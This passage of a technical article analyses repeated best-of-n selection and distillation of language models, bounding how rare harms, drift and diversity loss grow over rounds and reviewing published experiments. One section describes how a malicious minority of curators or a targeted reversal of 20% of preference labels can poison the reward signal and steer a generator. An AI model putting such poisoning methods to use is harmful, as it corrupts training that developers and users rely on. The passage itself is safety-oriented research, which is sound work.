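When the rewards alternate, the exponents add, and the compromise answer C has the highest total. When each choice draws its own reward, C ranks second under both rewards. Its probability is multiplied by 0.78 in the first round and eventually falls to zero. The model keeps the top answer for each reward, so it also ends up closer to π₀ than when the rewards alternate.

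Falahati and colleagues proved that the final shares lie close to how often each reward is used to choose, under two main conditions. Answers outside the two groups of favourites must lose probability in every round, and each reward must score the other's favourites much lower than its own. With a gap of 3, as in the example, the favourites of a reward used for 80% of the choices end up as 79% to 84% of the answers. Repeated selection therefore need not lead to a single type of answer, but the model can still lose the answer that would have satisfied both groups.

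Disagreement can also change which answer wins. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, each person's reward for an answer is r plus a random term ε. For large n, the random terms average out, and selection acts as though the reward were r + ln E[exp(ε)]. If ε is Gaussian with standard deviation s, this adds s²/2 to the reward, so this kind of probabilistic choice favours divisive answers. Suppose everyone rates one summary 1, while ratings of another average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 1. The second has an effective reward of 1.2 and displaces the first over repeated rounds.

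Offering users more candidates can give a malicious minority more influence. Suppose a fraction φ of users pick a rare harmful answer whenever they see it, and all other users reject it whenever they have an alternative. The answer is about n times as likely to appear among n candidates as in a single draw, so one round multiplies its probability by about φn. If 20% of users are malicious and each sees four candidates, the factor is 0.8 and the answer dies out. With ten candidates, its probability roughly doubles each round at first, then levels off at about 17%.

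Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that the loop still improves the model for honest users if their exponentiated reward correlates positively with that of malicious users across the model's answers. In that case, the average of exp(r) for honest users keeps rising. If the correlation is negative, the average may fall.

They also tested an attack on an image generator, using an uncorrupted reward that favoured some image classes over others. The attacker reversed the 20% of preference labels that would do the most damage. Over repeated rounds, the generator came to produce mainly the three least favoured classes. Randomly reversing the same number of labels did much less harm, though the effects varied between runs. The targeted attack was so effective partly because the labels were used to train the reward model that guided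 selection, so the corrupted labels could influence every choice.

Users' preferences may also change in response to the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that people gradually come to prefer the features of whatever the model produces. Successive rewards then reinforce one another, and the model can settle permanently on an answer that gained an early lead. Which answer this is depends on the starting point, and it may not be the one users originally liked best.

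The proof covers only favourites that already have a large lead. With four candidates, moderately consistent choices and answers that share no features, the favourite must start with about 89% of the model's answers, and users' preferences must already be close to the favourite. Wei and colleagues describe lock-in from even a slight advantage, which is plausible, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

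## What imperfect distillation does to the bounds

The results so far assume that each student reproduces the distribution of the selected answers exactly. A neural network only approximates that distribution, and the cost bound accounts only for selection, not for harm that training adds. Each later round can multiply this added harm by up to n, as it can the base model's own harm.

### The training losses

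Let S be the distribution of the selected answers and π the student's. Two KL divergences measure the mismatch:

forward KL = KL(S ‖ π) = Σ S(y) ln[S(y)/π(y)]

backward KL = KL(π ‖ S) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/S(y)]

Both are zero only when the student matches S. When it cannot, they favour different students.

Forward KL averages over the selected answers. The developer minimises it by ordinary fine-tuning, which maximises the average log-probability that the student assigns to those answers. Forward KL is infinite if the student assigns zero probability to any answer that selection can return. Training therefore spreads the student's probability widely, even if some of it goes to answers that selection would never return.

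Backward KL averages over the student's own answers. For a model that never repeats an answer, S(y) is π₀(y)·n·u^(n−1) in the first round, so

KL(π ‖ S) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (n−1)·E_π[ln u] − ln n

Minimising backward KL amounts to reinforcement learning with ln u as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/(n−1). The developer can use a policy gradient, which samples answers from the student and raises or lowers the probability of each according to its reward. Backward KL is infinite if the student gives any answer that S never gives, so training concentrates the student on answers that are common in S.

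Suppose the selected summaries split evenly between two styles. One possible student uses only one style. Another uses each style 40% of the time and produces a garbled blend the other 20%. Forward KL is infinite for the first student and ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22 nats, for the second. Backward KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the first and infinite for the second.

BOND minimises the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of forward and backward KL. Sessa and colleagues found that with equal weights, both divergences fell and quantiles rose about as much as with backward KL alone.

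Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used only backward KL. In their method n is just a number in the loss, so a larger n needs no extra candidates. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, combined forward KL with a contrastive loss that also uses the worst of the n answers. Exact best-of-n widens the gap in log-probability between the best and worst answers by an average of

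(n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

which is 18.1 nats for n = 8, and the contrastive loss trains the student towards this figure. On its own, this loss has a loophole. The student can make both answers less likely, provided that the worst one falls further, and the lost probability has to go somewhere. In the experiments of Gui and colleagues it tended to go to very long answers, and adding the forward KL term prevented this. Their estimates of KL divergence from the base model also failed to reflect large changes in answer length.

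### Estimating quantiles

To use backward KL, the developer needs the quantile u of every answer the student gives. The usual method is to draw M answers from the anchor and count the fraction that the student's answer beats or equals. The estimate has a standard error of √[u(1−u)/M]. Because S contains u^(n−1), the resulting error in ln S is about

(n−1)·√[(1−u)/(uM)]

With M = 16 samples, the error for a median answer is 0.25 nats (a factor of about 1.3) at n = 2 and 3.75 nats (a factor of about 40) at n = 16. Selected answers typically fall near quantile 1 − 1/n, where the error is roughly √(n/M), so M has to grow in proportion to n to keep the error constant.

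When n is large, a small sample cannot distinguish between answers near the top of the ranking. Best-of-1,024 raises the probability of an answer at quantile 0.999 about 10,000 times as much as that of an answer at 0.99. But the answer at 0.99 beats all sixteen samples 85% of the time, and both answers then get the same estimated quantile, 1. Small rounds with a moving anchor avoid this problem. After seven exact rounds of best-of-2, the same two answers are at quantiles 0.88 and 0.28 of the new model, and sixteen samples can easily separate them.

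Taking the log of a noisy quantile estimate adds a downward bias. For example, an answer at quantile 0.1 has a 19% chance of beating none of sixteen samples, which makes its estimated log quantile minus infinity unless the developer sets a floor.

Amini and colleagues used 5,000 prompts to test how many samples their estimates needed. For every prompt, a standard statistical test found no difference between estimates from 250 and 600 samples. But at the usual 5% level, such a test misses gaps smaller than about 0.1. With n = 100, the value they used for summarisation, moving an answer up by just 0.01, from quantile 0.99 to the very top, changes its probability under S by a factor of 2.7. The test is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate near the top, where small errors matter most.

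With only two anchor samples per prompt, J-BOND replaces ln u with a cruder reward, which is −ln 16 if an answer scores below both samples and 0 otherwise. The average reward is −ln 16·(1−u)², which equals ln u for a median answer. Because a policy gradient is linear in the reward, the noise averages out over training, without the bias that comes from taking the logarithm of a noisy estimate. But the optimum differs slightly from best-of-2. If the backward term acted alone, the best answers would become 1.91 times as likely, rather than twice as likely, and the worst would keep 12% of their probability instead of almost none. The cost bound of 2 per round would still hold.

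Sessa and colleagues also trained a model to predict quantiles from the prompt and answer. With one anchor sample per prompt, it worked about as well as drawing sixteen. A learned estimator can share information between similar prompts, but for the same reason it may repeat its mistakes across all of them.

### How a small average error can hide a harm

A student can be close to the selected answers in forward KL and still do something they never do, just as an imitator can with the people it copies. If the student produces such a harm with probability e and scales all its other probabilities down evenly, the forward KL is

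−ln(1 − e) ≈ e

A forward KL of 0.01 nats therefore allows the harm in about 1% of answers. Over an answer of 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model generates one at a time), 0.01 nats averages 0.0001 nats per token.

Backward KL is infinite for the same student. If the selected answers do contain a little of the harm, the limit is looser but still tighter than that of forward KL:

| Harm rate among selected answers | Highest student rate at forward KL of 0.01 nats | Highest student rate at backward KL of 0.01 nats |
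|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0% | 0 |
| One in a billion | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| One in a million | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| One in a thousand | 1.4% | 0.8% |

An equally weighted Jeffreys loss of 0.01 nats caps each divergence at 0.02, so it keeps much of this protection.

In practice, the developer can only estimate backward KL from answers sampled from the student. If the student gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, that answer appears in about one of every 78 batches of 128, the batch size that Sessa and colleagues used for Gemma. Until it appears, the estimate doesn't reflect the harm and the gradient does nothing to remove it.

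Backward KL also has a weakness, because it can stay small when the student stops giving some answers. If the student drops a set of answers that makes up 1% of S, backward KL is only 0.01 nats, whereas forward KL is infinite. The probability of every other answer rises by only 1%, so the cost bound hardly changes, but later rounds cannot select the dropped answers.

### How errors grow over rounds

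Let c_i be the expected cost of π_i. Selecting from π_{i−1} multiplies its expected cost by at most n. Let e_i be the harm newly introduced by distillation, measured as the increase in expected cost over that of the selected answers. Then

c_i ≤ n·c_{i−1} + e_i

Applying this twice gives c₂ ≤ n²c₀ + n·e₁ + e₂, and so on. If no round introduces more than e, the error terms form a geometric series:

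c_k ≤ n^k·c₀ + e·(n^k − 1)/(n − 1)

Suppose we run five rounds of best-of-4, and each distillation makes one more answer in 10,000 harmful. Then n^k is 1,024 and (1,024 − 1)/3 is 341, so distillation error alone allows a harm rate of 341 × 0.0001, or 3.4%. If the base model's harm rate is one in a million, the first term adds only 1,024 × 0.000001, or 0.1%.

Early errors matter most because later rounds can multiply them. The first round's error can grow 256-fold, which accounts for 2.56 of the 3.41 percentage points, while the fifth round's error contributes 0.01. A developer with a limited budget for checking students should therefore use most of it on the first student.

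The number of rounds matters too, even between routes that are equivalent under exact distillation:

| Route to best-of-1,024 | Multiplier on e | Harm allowed by distillation error when e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of best-of-2 | 1,023 | 10.2% |
| Five rounds of best-of-4 | 341 | 3.4% |
| Two rounds of best-of-32 | 33 | 0.33% |
| One round of best-of-1,024 | 1 | 0.01% |

The comparison assumes the same error in every round, which is unfair to rounds with small n because their quantile estimates are more accurate and each student has less to learn. Best-of-2 does at least as well as best-of-4 only if each of its rounds introduces at most a third as much harm.

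It is difficult to verify that e is small. For costs between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that e is at most √(d/2), where d is the distillation error, measured as KL divergence in nats in either direction. Guaranteeing that e is at most 0.0001 for every such cost would require d to be at most 0.00000002 nats. A developer would do better to measure particular harms directly.

The recursion describes the worst case, in which the reward model ranks the new harm at the top in every later round. If the harm is unrelated to rank, the errors add, totaling 0.05% over the five rounds. If the reward model ranks the harm last, each round of selection removes almost all the harm introduced earlier, leaving about 0.01% from the final distillation. Distillation errors that produce garbled, low-scoring text are therefore much less dangerous than those that produce fluent, high-scoring fabrications.

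Without selection, n is 1 and errors can only add. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues studied this case in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave models traits such as sycophancy, then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In one setting, where the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

The result changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and always marked the latest model's answer as better than the initial model's. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the last model, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the initial one. Restarting would make no difference if distillation were perfect, so this is evidence that errors carried in the weights affect the result. The experiments imposed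 this preference artificially, and a real reward model might not favour the trait.

### Students that learn only part of the target

A student that stops partway between its starting model and its target can do more harm than either. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that a small, idealised backward-KL step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward. The step helps only if the answers the teacher favours more than the student does tend to have higher rewards.

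For example, suppose a student gives an excellent, a mediocre and a bad answer with probabilities 2%, 58% and 40%, and the teacher gives them with probabilities 50%, 10% and 40%. Repeated small steps take the student through distributions proportional to weighted geometric means of the two. Halfway along, the student gives the bad answer with probability 54%, although the probability was 40% for both the original student and the teacher.

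An exact best-of-n target avoids this problem because it always gives more weight to higher-ranked answers. The halfway distribution is proportional to π₀(y)·u^((n−1)/2), which is best-of-(n+1)/2. This is a smaller selection, so a student that stops there still satisfies the cost bound.

However, a real network learns to predict tokens rather than adjusting whole answers independently, and it may learn how good answers begin before it learns how to finish them. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) illustrates this with two ways of doing a task.

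| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing route 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Success on route 1 | 10% | 95% |
| Success on route 2 | 80% | 90% |
| Overall success | 66% | 94% |

*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* gives a hypothetical example in which the student copies the teacher's choice of route but not its skill, and its success rate falls to 24%. Best-of-n could create a similar situation if a risky opening scores well only when the rest of the answer succeeds. The selected answers would then contain many risky openings and few of the failures that usually follow them.

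Such failures can go unnoticed when the student and teacher agree on individual tokens. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) examines students that train on their own partial answers, with a teacher scoring each token. In one case, the student and teacher disagreed about the token that ends an answer, and further training made the student's text repetitive. Once the repetition began, the teacher was also more likely to repeat, so the two still largely agreed on the next token.

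For diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in masked words, the gap can be extreme. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a student can have zero forward KL on every partial text seen in training and still produce a distribution whose total variation distance from the data is close to 1, because its own generation process reaches partial texts that training never covered. A left-to-right model cannot fail in exactly this way, since if it has zero error on every opening the target can produce, it reproduces the target.

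### Prompts outside the training set

Running best-of-n directly works on any prompt, since it draws and ranks candidates for each one. A student has to generalise from its training prompts, and the losses don't guarantee that it will behave like best-of-n on others.

Amini and colleagues trained summarisers on posts from two Reddit forums about relationships and tested them on posts from other forums, where performance was mostly about the same. This is encouraging for average quality, but the test did not measure rare harms, and switching forums is a fairly small change.

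The average error over all prompts can be low even when the error on a few prompts is high. Suppose distillation introduces harm only on one kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the student answers 10% of these prompts harmfully. The average error is then one in 10,000, as in the worked example. If the reward model ranks the harmful answers highest, three more exact rounds of best-of-4 raise their rate on these prompts from 10% to 99.9%. The average over all traffic still cannot exceed 0.1%, which is far below the recursion's upper bound of 3.4%.

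Training on some prompts also changes the answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers to questions it can solve, its answers to unsolved questions become less varied too. The trained model eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples. Exact selection on each prompt would leave the answers to other prompts unchanged.

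### Loss of diversity

Even exact best-of-n makes answers less varied, and imperfect distillation can reduce the variety further. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) attributes the decline of models trained on their own outputs to errors from finite samples, the limits of the network and the training procedure. In an idealised loop with no new human data, the model eventually gives only one answer, and each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

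Finite samples alone therefore don't raise expected harm. An answer that starts at one in a million has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming the only answer, so its expected probability stays the same. The harm introduced in each round must come from systematic errors in what the network learns. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) gives an example without reward-based selection. Over four generations of training on the previous model's answers, the share of answers supported by the supplied medical text fell.

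When a reward drives the loop, outputs can lose variety while still scoring well. In one configuration tested in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 85 to 33 over four rounds, while accuracy rose from 35% to 39%. In another, the number of distinct outputs fell from 96 to 7, and accuracy dropped from 31% to 28%. Losing variety weakens later rounds of best-of-n because selecting among identical candidates has no effect. The KL divergence of each round then shrinks, which a developer could mistake for successful convergence.

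Some of the loss may come from a software fault. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on its own text. When their sampling software reused the same random numbers for every prompt and every generation, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. The share ended at 0.95 when the software used new random numbers in each generation, and stayed above 0.99 when it used separate ones for each prompt.

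The same fault could undermine best-of-n directly. If a developer submits n copies of a prompt as separate requests with one shared seed, the candidates will be nearly identical, and the round will apply much less selection than it would with n independent samples. Correct sampling does not prevent every failure. Of the eight models that Liu and Han trained without reusing random numbers, three became incoherent within three generations while their diversity scores stayed high.

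## What experiments on repeated distillation have measured

With a fixed reward and exact distillation, k rounds of best-of-n would produce the same model as one round of best-of-n^k. Experiments with real networks show that repeated rounds can keep raising the proxy reward. In one experiment, repeated rounds moved the model about as far as a single large round did for the same gain. The published results do not show whether each round multiplies the effective n by the expected factor.

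### Reading an effective n from a trained model

A student's effective n is the size of the single best-of-n selection from the base model that would match it. Best-of-n beats the base model with odds of n to 1, so a measured win rate W gives the estimate W/(1−W). The mean log quantile of the student's answers, L, gives another. For best-of-n,

L = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) ln u du = −1/n, so n = −1/L

The KL divergence gives a third, the value of n at which ln n − 1 + 1/n equals the measured divergence. All three agree for a model that matches best-of-n exactly, but they can differ for other models:

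| Model | KL from π₀ (nats) | n from win rate | n from mean log quantile | n from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best-of-16 | 1.84 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 19 | 19.3 | 26.2 |
| Best-of-16 for 90% of answers, base model for the rest | 1.44 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

The mean log quantile is the most sensitive to bad answers. A single answer at quantile 0.01 lowers the sum of log quantiles as much as 74 average answers from best-of-16 do. A student that usually does well but sometimes fails badly will therefore have a lower effective n by this measure than by its win rate.

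Comparing the mean log quantile with the KL divergence also shows how much of the drift was unnecessary. Let B be the best-of-n model with the same mean log quantile as the student π. The log ratio of B to the base model is ln n + (n−1)·ln u, and its average over the student's answers is ln n − 1 + 1/n. Hence

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ B) + ln n − 1 + 1/n

The student's divergence from the base model is thus best-of-n's divergence plus an excess, KL(π ‖ B), which is zero only if the student matches best-of-n. The student in the last row of the table has an effective n of 6.4, measured by mean log quantile. Its divergence is 1.44 nats and best-of-6.4's is 1.01 nats, so the excess is 0.43 nats.

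These formulas assume that answers do not repeat. On the two-answer coin, best-of-4 has an effective n of 2.6 by win rate, if a tie counts as half a win. Its effective n by mean log quantile is 23, because the better answer beats or equals every answer and so has quantile 1. Breaking ties at random when estimating quantiles lowers the 23 to 2.5. Both estimates are then below the true value of 4, so the direction of the error is predictable.

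Averaging over prompts can also give a misleading effective n, because the prompts that improved least dominate the result. If training makes the policy match best-of-16 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the other half, the effective n is 2.6 when computed from the average win rate and 1.9 when computed from the mean log quantile.

The mean log quantile, like the win rate, needs many samples when n is large. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 answers from the student and compares each with 32 fresh answers from the base model. The standard error of the effective n estimated from the mean log quantile is about 4% at n = 16 and 18% at n = 1,024. At n = 32,000, which corresponds to fifteen rounds of best-of-2 or a KL divergence of 9.4 nats, the base model would win only about one of the 32,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, the developer could conclude from this sample only that n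 is large.

### Repeated rounds on news summaries

The closest published test is by Sessa and colleagues, who used XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, to summarise and started from that model. A second T5 model provided the reward by scoring whether the article supported the summary.

Sessa and colleagues compared single-round distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 with repeated distillation of best-of-2 and best-of-4. In the repeated runs, the current student replaced the anchor every 1,000 training steps. All the runs used the equally weighted Jeffreys loss.

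Rewards and log quantiles levelled off early in the single-round runs, and earliest for the smallest n. In the repeated runs they kept rising, faster with best-of-4 than with best-of-2. This matches the theory, since a model distilled from best-of-4 stops improving once it matches a fixed target, but a moving anchor keeps raising the target.

Exact distillation would also make specific predictions for the end of each 1,000-step period:

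| Training steps | Best-of-2: effective n | Mean log quantile | KL (nats) | Best-of-4: effective n | Mean log quantile | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | −0.500 | 0.19 | 4 | −0.250 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 4 | −0.250 | 0.64 | 16 | −0.063 | 1.84 |
| 3,000 | 8 | −0.125 | 1.20 | 64 | −0.016 | 3.17 |
| 4,000 | 16 | −0.063 | 1.84 | 256 | −0.004 | 4.55 |

The mean log quantile should therefore halve in each period with best-of-2 and fall to a quarter with best-of-4. Sessa and colleagues plotted the quantities needed to check this but did not convert them into an effective n or compare them with these predictions.

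They plotted the mean log quantile against the KL divergence from the original model and found essentially the same trade-off for repeated and single-round runs. This is evidence against excess drift, because if each distillation had added changes unrelated to the ranking and these had built up, the repeated runs would have needed more KL divergence to reach the same quantiles.

However, a student can stay on this curve even if it falls short of its target in every round. Suppose each period takes the student only halfway to its best-of-2 target, measured in log probability. Each period then amounts to best-of-1.5, so after four periods the student matches best-of-5.1 instead of best-of-16. Its mean log quantile is −0.198 and its KL divergence is 0.82 nats, which is where best-of-5.1 lies on the curve. The shared trade-off therefore supports the claim that repeated rounds produce best-of-n-type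 models, but it does not confirm that k rounds reach best-of-n^k.

### Linear drift in Gemma

Sessa and colleagues also used J-BOND to train the chat model Gemma 7B. They compared it with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, at four strengths of KL penalty towards the original model. The REINFORCE results depended heavily on this strength. Stronger penalties kept the model closer to the original but lowered the reward. With J-BOND, the reward kept rising while the KL divergence from the original model grew linearly.

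Under repeated best-of-n, KL divergence should grow linearly after the first few rounds, with each round adding nearly ln n nats. J-BOND has no separate rounds, but Sessa and colleagues estimate that its averaged anchor moved about as fast as one replaced every 50 steps. If each 50-step period were an exact round of best-of-2, the divergence would grow by about 0.69 nats per period after the first few and reach about 12.9 nats after 1,000 steps.

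If each period multiplies the effective n by m, the divergence eventually grows by ln m per period, whatever m is, so a straight line alone does not show that each period was a full round. The slope would give the actual strength of each period, provided that none of the drift was excess. For example, a rise of 0.1 nats per 50 steps would mean that m was only 1.11.

Drift that doesn't raise the reward can also make KL divergence grow linearly. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, and the squared distance covered by a random walk grows in proportion to the number of steps. The rising reward shows that Gemma's drift was not all random, but some of it could have been. J-BOND with an averaged anchor reached the same reward as a version whose anchor was replaced every 50 steps, with noticeably lower KL divergence, so at least the second version drifted more than that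 reward required.

J-BOND also achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than any of the REINFORCE runs. The exact solution to REINFORCE's objective is the tilted distribution, which has the highest average reward possible for its KL divergence. REINFORCE must therefore have fallen short of its own optimum, and J-BOND did better because it trained the network more effectively, not because best-of-n is a better target.

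Sessa and colleagues also varied how closely the anchor followed the student, using the smaller Gemma 2B. The reward rose faster when the anchor followed more closely. That fits the theory, because the run then completes more rounds in the same number of steps, but again they did not measure how many rounds' worth of selection each run achieved.

### Three rounds with Llama 3

Yang and colleagues tested a variant of J-BOND on Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran three iterations, each using 20,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with a small model called PairRM as the judge. They compared the variant with an existing method, SPPO, and their own method, WIND, both trained on the same judge's preferences.

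The main test of chat quality was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10:

| Iteration | J-BOND variant | SPPO | WIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.86 | 8.03 | 7.99 |
| 2 | 7.85 | 7.94 | 8.06 |
| 3 | 7.78 | 7.91 | 8.20 |

The J-BOND variant's decline is small. Nearly all of it comes from the second part of the questions, where the average fell by 0.15. Over 80 answers, that is about 12 points in total, equivalent to losing one point on roughly one answer in seven. Yang and colleagues report regressions for the variant on three other benchmarks, but its scores there hardly changed. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 76.1% after both the first and the third iteration. Its score fell by 0.3 percentage points on a test of common sense and rose by 0.1 on a test of general knowledge.

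These results don't show whether the effects of the rounds accumulated as predicted. Three exact rounds of best-of-2 would make the model beat the original 89% of the time according to PairRM, the judge that guided training. Yang and colleagues reported neither this win rate nor the KL divergence. MT-Bench uses a different judge, so its scores could fall either because distillation stopped working or because it worked and over-optimised PairRM.

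PairRM compares answers in pairs, and such a judge could prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. The answers would then have no ranking, so none would have a quantile. A developer could still measure a win rate over the original model, but could not assume that it corresponds to an effective n.

Yang and colleagues also ran a separate simulation with 20 prompts and 100 possible answers to each, where they could calculate every probability exactly. Repeated best-of-n converged to the limit their theory predicted. This confirms the mathematics of exact selection, but no neural network had to learn the selected distribution.

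### Larger drift in reinforcement learning

Other multi-round experiments have used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, and their KL divergences are far larger than selection would produce. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model in each of four rounds and compared their models at divergences of up to about 250 nats from the original. Exact best-of-2 would take about 290 rounds to reach 200 nats. A model that reached 200 nats through selection alone would outscore the original so reliably that no feasible number of comparisons could measure its effective n.

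Quality also differed between rounds at similar KL divergences. Beyond about 200 nats, models from the first round scored below zero on the larger reward model that stood in for human judges. Models from the fourth round still scored above zero at similar divergences, because they had trained against better reward models. The KL divergence in one round is therefore a poor guide to how much over-optimisation to expect at the same divergence in another.

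In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) measured drift over six rounds of training Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, on mathematics. In each round, they collected 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems and trained a teacher on this fixed batch for many more steps than usual. They then trained a student from the round's starting model, using the teacher's token probabilities as the reward and limiting how far the student could move. The student became the starting model for the next round.

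Chen and colleagues reported the KL divergence per token, whereas the formulas for best-of-n apply to whole answers. The divergence for a whole answer is the average per token multiplied by the average number of tokens. Qwen3-4B's answers to one set of competition problems averaged about 20,000 tokens, which gives these rough conversions:

| Student after round | Average score (%) | KL from base per token (nats) | Approximate KL per answer (nats) |
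|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 71.1 | 0.010 | 200 |
| 2 | 73.6 | 0.026 | 520 |
| 3 | 76.4 | 0.037 | 740 |
| 4 | 79.3 | 0.062 | 1,240 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 0.065 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 80.6 | 0.073 | 1,460 |

The later conversions are probably too low, because the model's answers became noticeably longer in the fourth round. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions and probably overstate the improvement, because Chen and colleagues used one of the three, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, to choose between training settings. The score on that competition rose by 17.6 points, compared with 8.1 and 12.4 on the other two.

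Selection could achieve the same improvement with far less drift. If all the problems were equally hard, best-of-1.4 with a perfect checker would raise accuracy from 67.9% to 80.6% and move the model only 0.04 nats per answer. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true minimum is higher, but it is very unlikely to be thousands of times higher. Almost all the measured drift must have been in how the model reasoned and wrote, rather than in how often it reached the right answer. Small changes to every token can add up to a very large divergence over 20,000 tokens.

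The first three rounds used the same method, so they give some indication of how drift accumulates. If every round had moved the model by 0.010 nats per token in the same direction, the total would have grown with the square of the number of rounds, to 0.040 and then 0.090. If the directions had been unrelated, it would have grown in proportion to the number of rounds, to 0.020 and then 0.030. The measured totals were 0.026 and 0.037, much closer to proportional growth. This comparison assumes that the steps were equal, but Chen and colleagues did not report whether they were. From the fourth round on, they changed how they derived the student's reward from the teacher, so the later figures do not describe repetition of a single procedure.

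Chen and colleagues argue that distillation removes drift that does not help performance. In the first round, the student achieved 54% of the teacher's gain with a quarter of its KL divergence. This is weak evidence on its own, because a student that simply went halfway towards the teacher would use about a quarter of the divergence. An early version of the teacher is a better comparison. It scored 70.6% at a divergence of 0.022 nats per token, while the student scored 71.1% at less than half that divergence.

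Without distillation, a second round of training that started from the early teacher lowered the average score to 68.4%, and one that started from the fully trained teacher raised it only from 73.8% to 74.0%. The distilled student reached 73.6% in its second round and kept improving, while staying closer to the base model than the fully trained teacher had been after one round.

Chen and colleagues reduced the drift further by adding a term to the student's training that rewarded varied output. With the term, the divergence after three rounds was 0.032 nats per token instead of 0.037. Scores on the two competitions they reported also rose, from 84.5% to 85.6% on one and from 73.5% to 76.0% on the other. Both runs used the same number of rounds, so the number of rounds does not determine the amount of drift, even for a single method.

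## Anchoring to the original model

A developer can anchor each round to the base model, π₀, so that the drift from earlier rounds fades instead of accumulating. This works only if the anchor is π₀ itself and the anchoring is strong enough. Weaker anchoring, or anchoring to a model that is updated along with the student, only slows the drift.

### Mixing in base-model answers

The simplest tie is through the training data. In each round, a share a of the training answers comes straight from π₀, and the rest are best-of-n selections from the current model. After exact distillation,

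π_{t+1}(y) = a·π₀(y) + (1−a)·S_t(y)

where S_t is the distribution of the selected answers. Selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under π_t. If M_t is the maximum ratio of π_t to π₀, then

M_{t+1} ≤ a + (1−a)·n·M_t

When (1−a)·n is below 1, which means that a exceeds 1 − 1/n, this bound approaches a finite limit:

M = a / [1 − (1−a)·n]

With best-of-2 and a = 0.6, the bound on expected cost, as a multiple of the base model's, starts at 1, rises to 1.4, 1.72 and 1.98 over the first three rounds, and never passes 3, however many rounds the developer runs. The share of base-model data needed to keep the bound from growing without limit rises with n. It must be more than half for best-of-2, more than three quarters for best-of-4 and more than about 94% for best-of-16.

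If the ranking stays fixed and answers don't repeat, the whole limiting distribution follows from one equation. Let F(u) be the probability that the limiting model's answer falls at or below quantile u of the base model. For best-of-2,

F(u) = a·u + (1−a)·F(u)²

F(u) = {1 − √[1 − 4a(1−a)u]} / [2(1−a)]

As u approaches 1 from below, the square root approaches |1 − 2a|. If a is at least a half, F approaches 1, as it should for an ordinary distribution. If a is smaller, F approaches only a/(1−a), and the remaining probability is concentrated on the very top answers. With a = 0.25, these make up two thirds of the model's answers.

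| Share a of base answers | Maximum ratio in the limit | KL from π₀ (nats) | Win rate over π₀ | Final rate of a top-ranked harm that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.019 | 56% | 1.5 in a million |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.087 | 61% | 3 in a million |
| 0.5 | no limit | 0.307 | 67% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | no limit | no limit | 85% | 67% |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 100% | 100% |

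Below the threshold, mixing still slows the growth of the cost bound. With a = 0.25, each round multiplies the largest ratio by about 1.5 instead of 2, so the bound after ten rounds is 86 rather than 1,024. But the harm in the last column reaches 22% of answers after 30 rounds and 66% after 40.

Above the threshold, the guarantee comes with a low win rate for the size of the cost bound. With a = 0.6, the limiting model beats π₀ 61% of the time with a cost bound of 3. A single unmixed round of best-of-2 gives a 67% win rate with a bound of 2, and best-of-3 gives 75% with a bound of 3. A developer who controls the number of rounds would do better to run fewer of them. Mixing makes more sense when nobody controls that number, for instance when people post their favourite generated images online and later models train on them.

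### What the stability theorems guarantee

Ferbach and colleagues analysed this kind of mixing for users who choose probabilistically among n candidates. They give the selected data a weight of λ for every unit of reference data, so λ = (1−a)/a. If the first model is the reference model and λ < 1/(n−1), which is the same threshold as above, they prove that after every round

KL(π_t ‖ π₀) ≤ −ln[1 − λ(n−1)]

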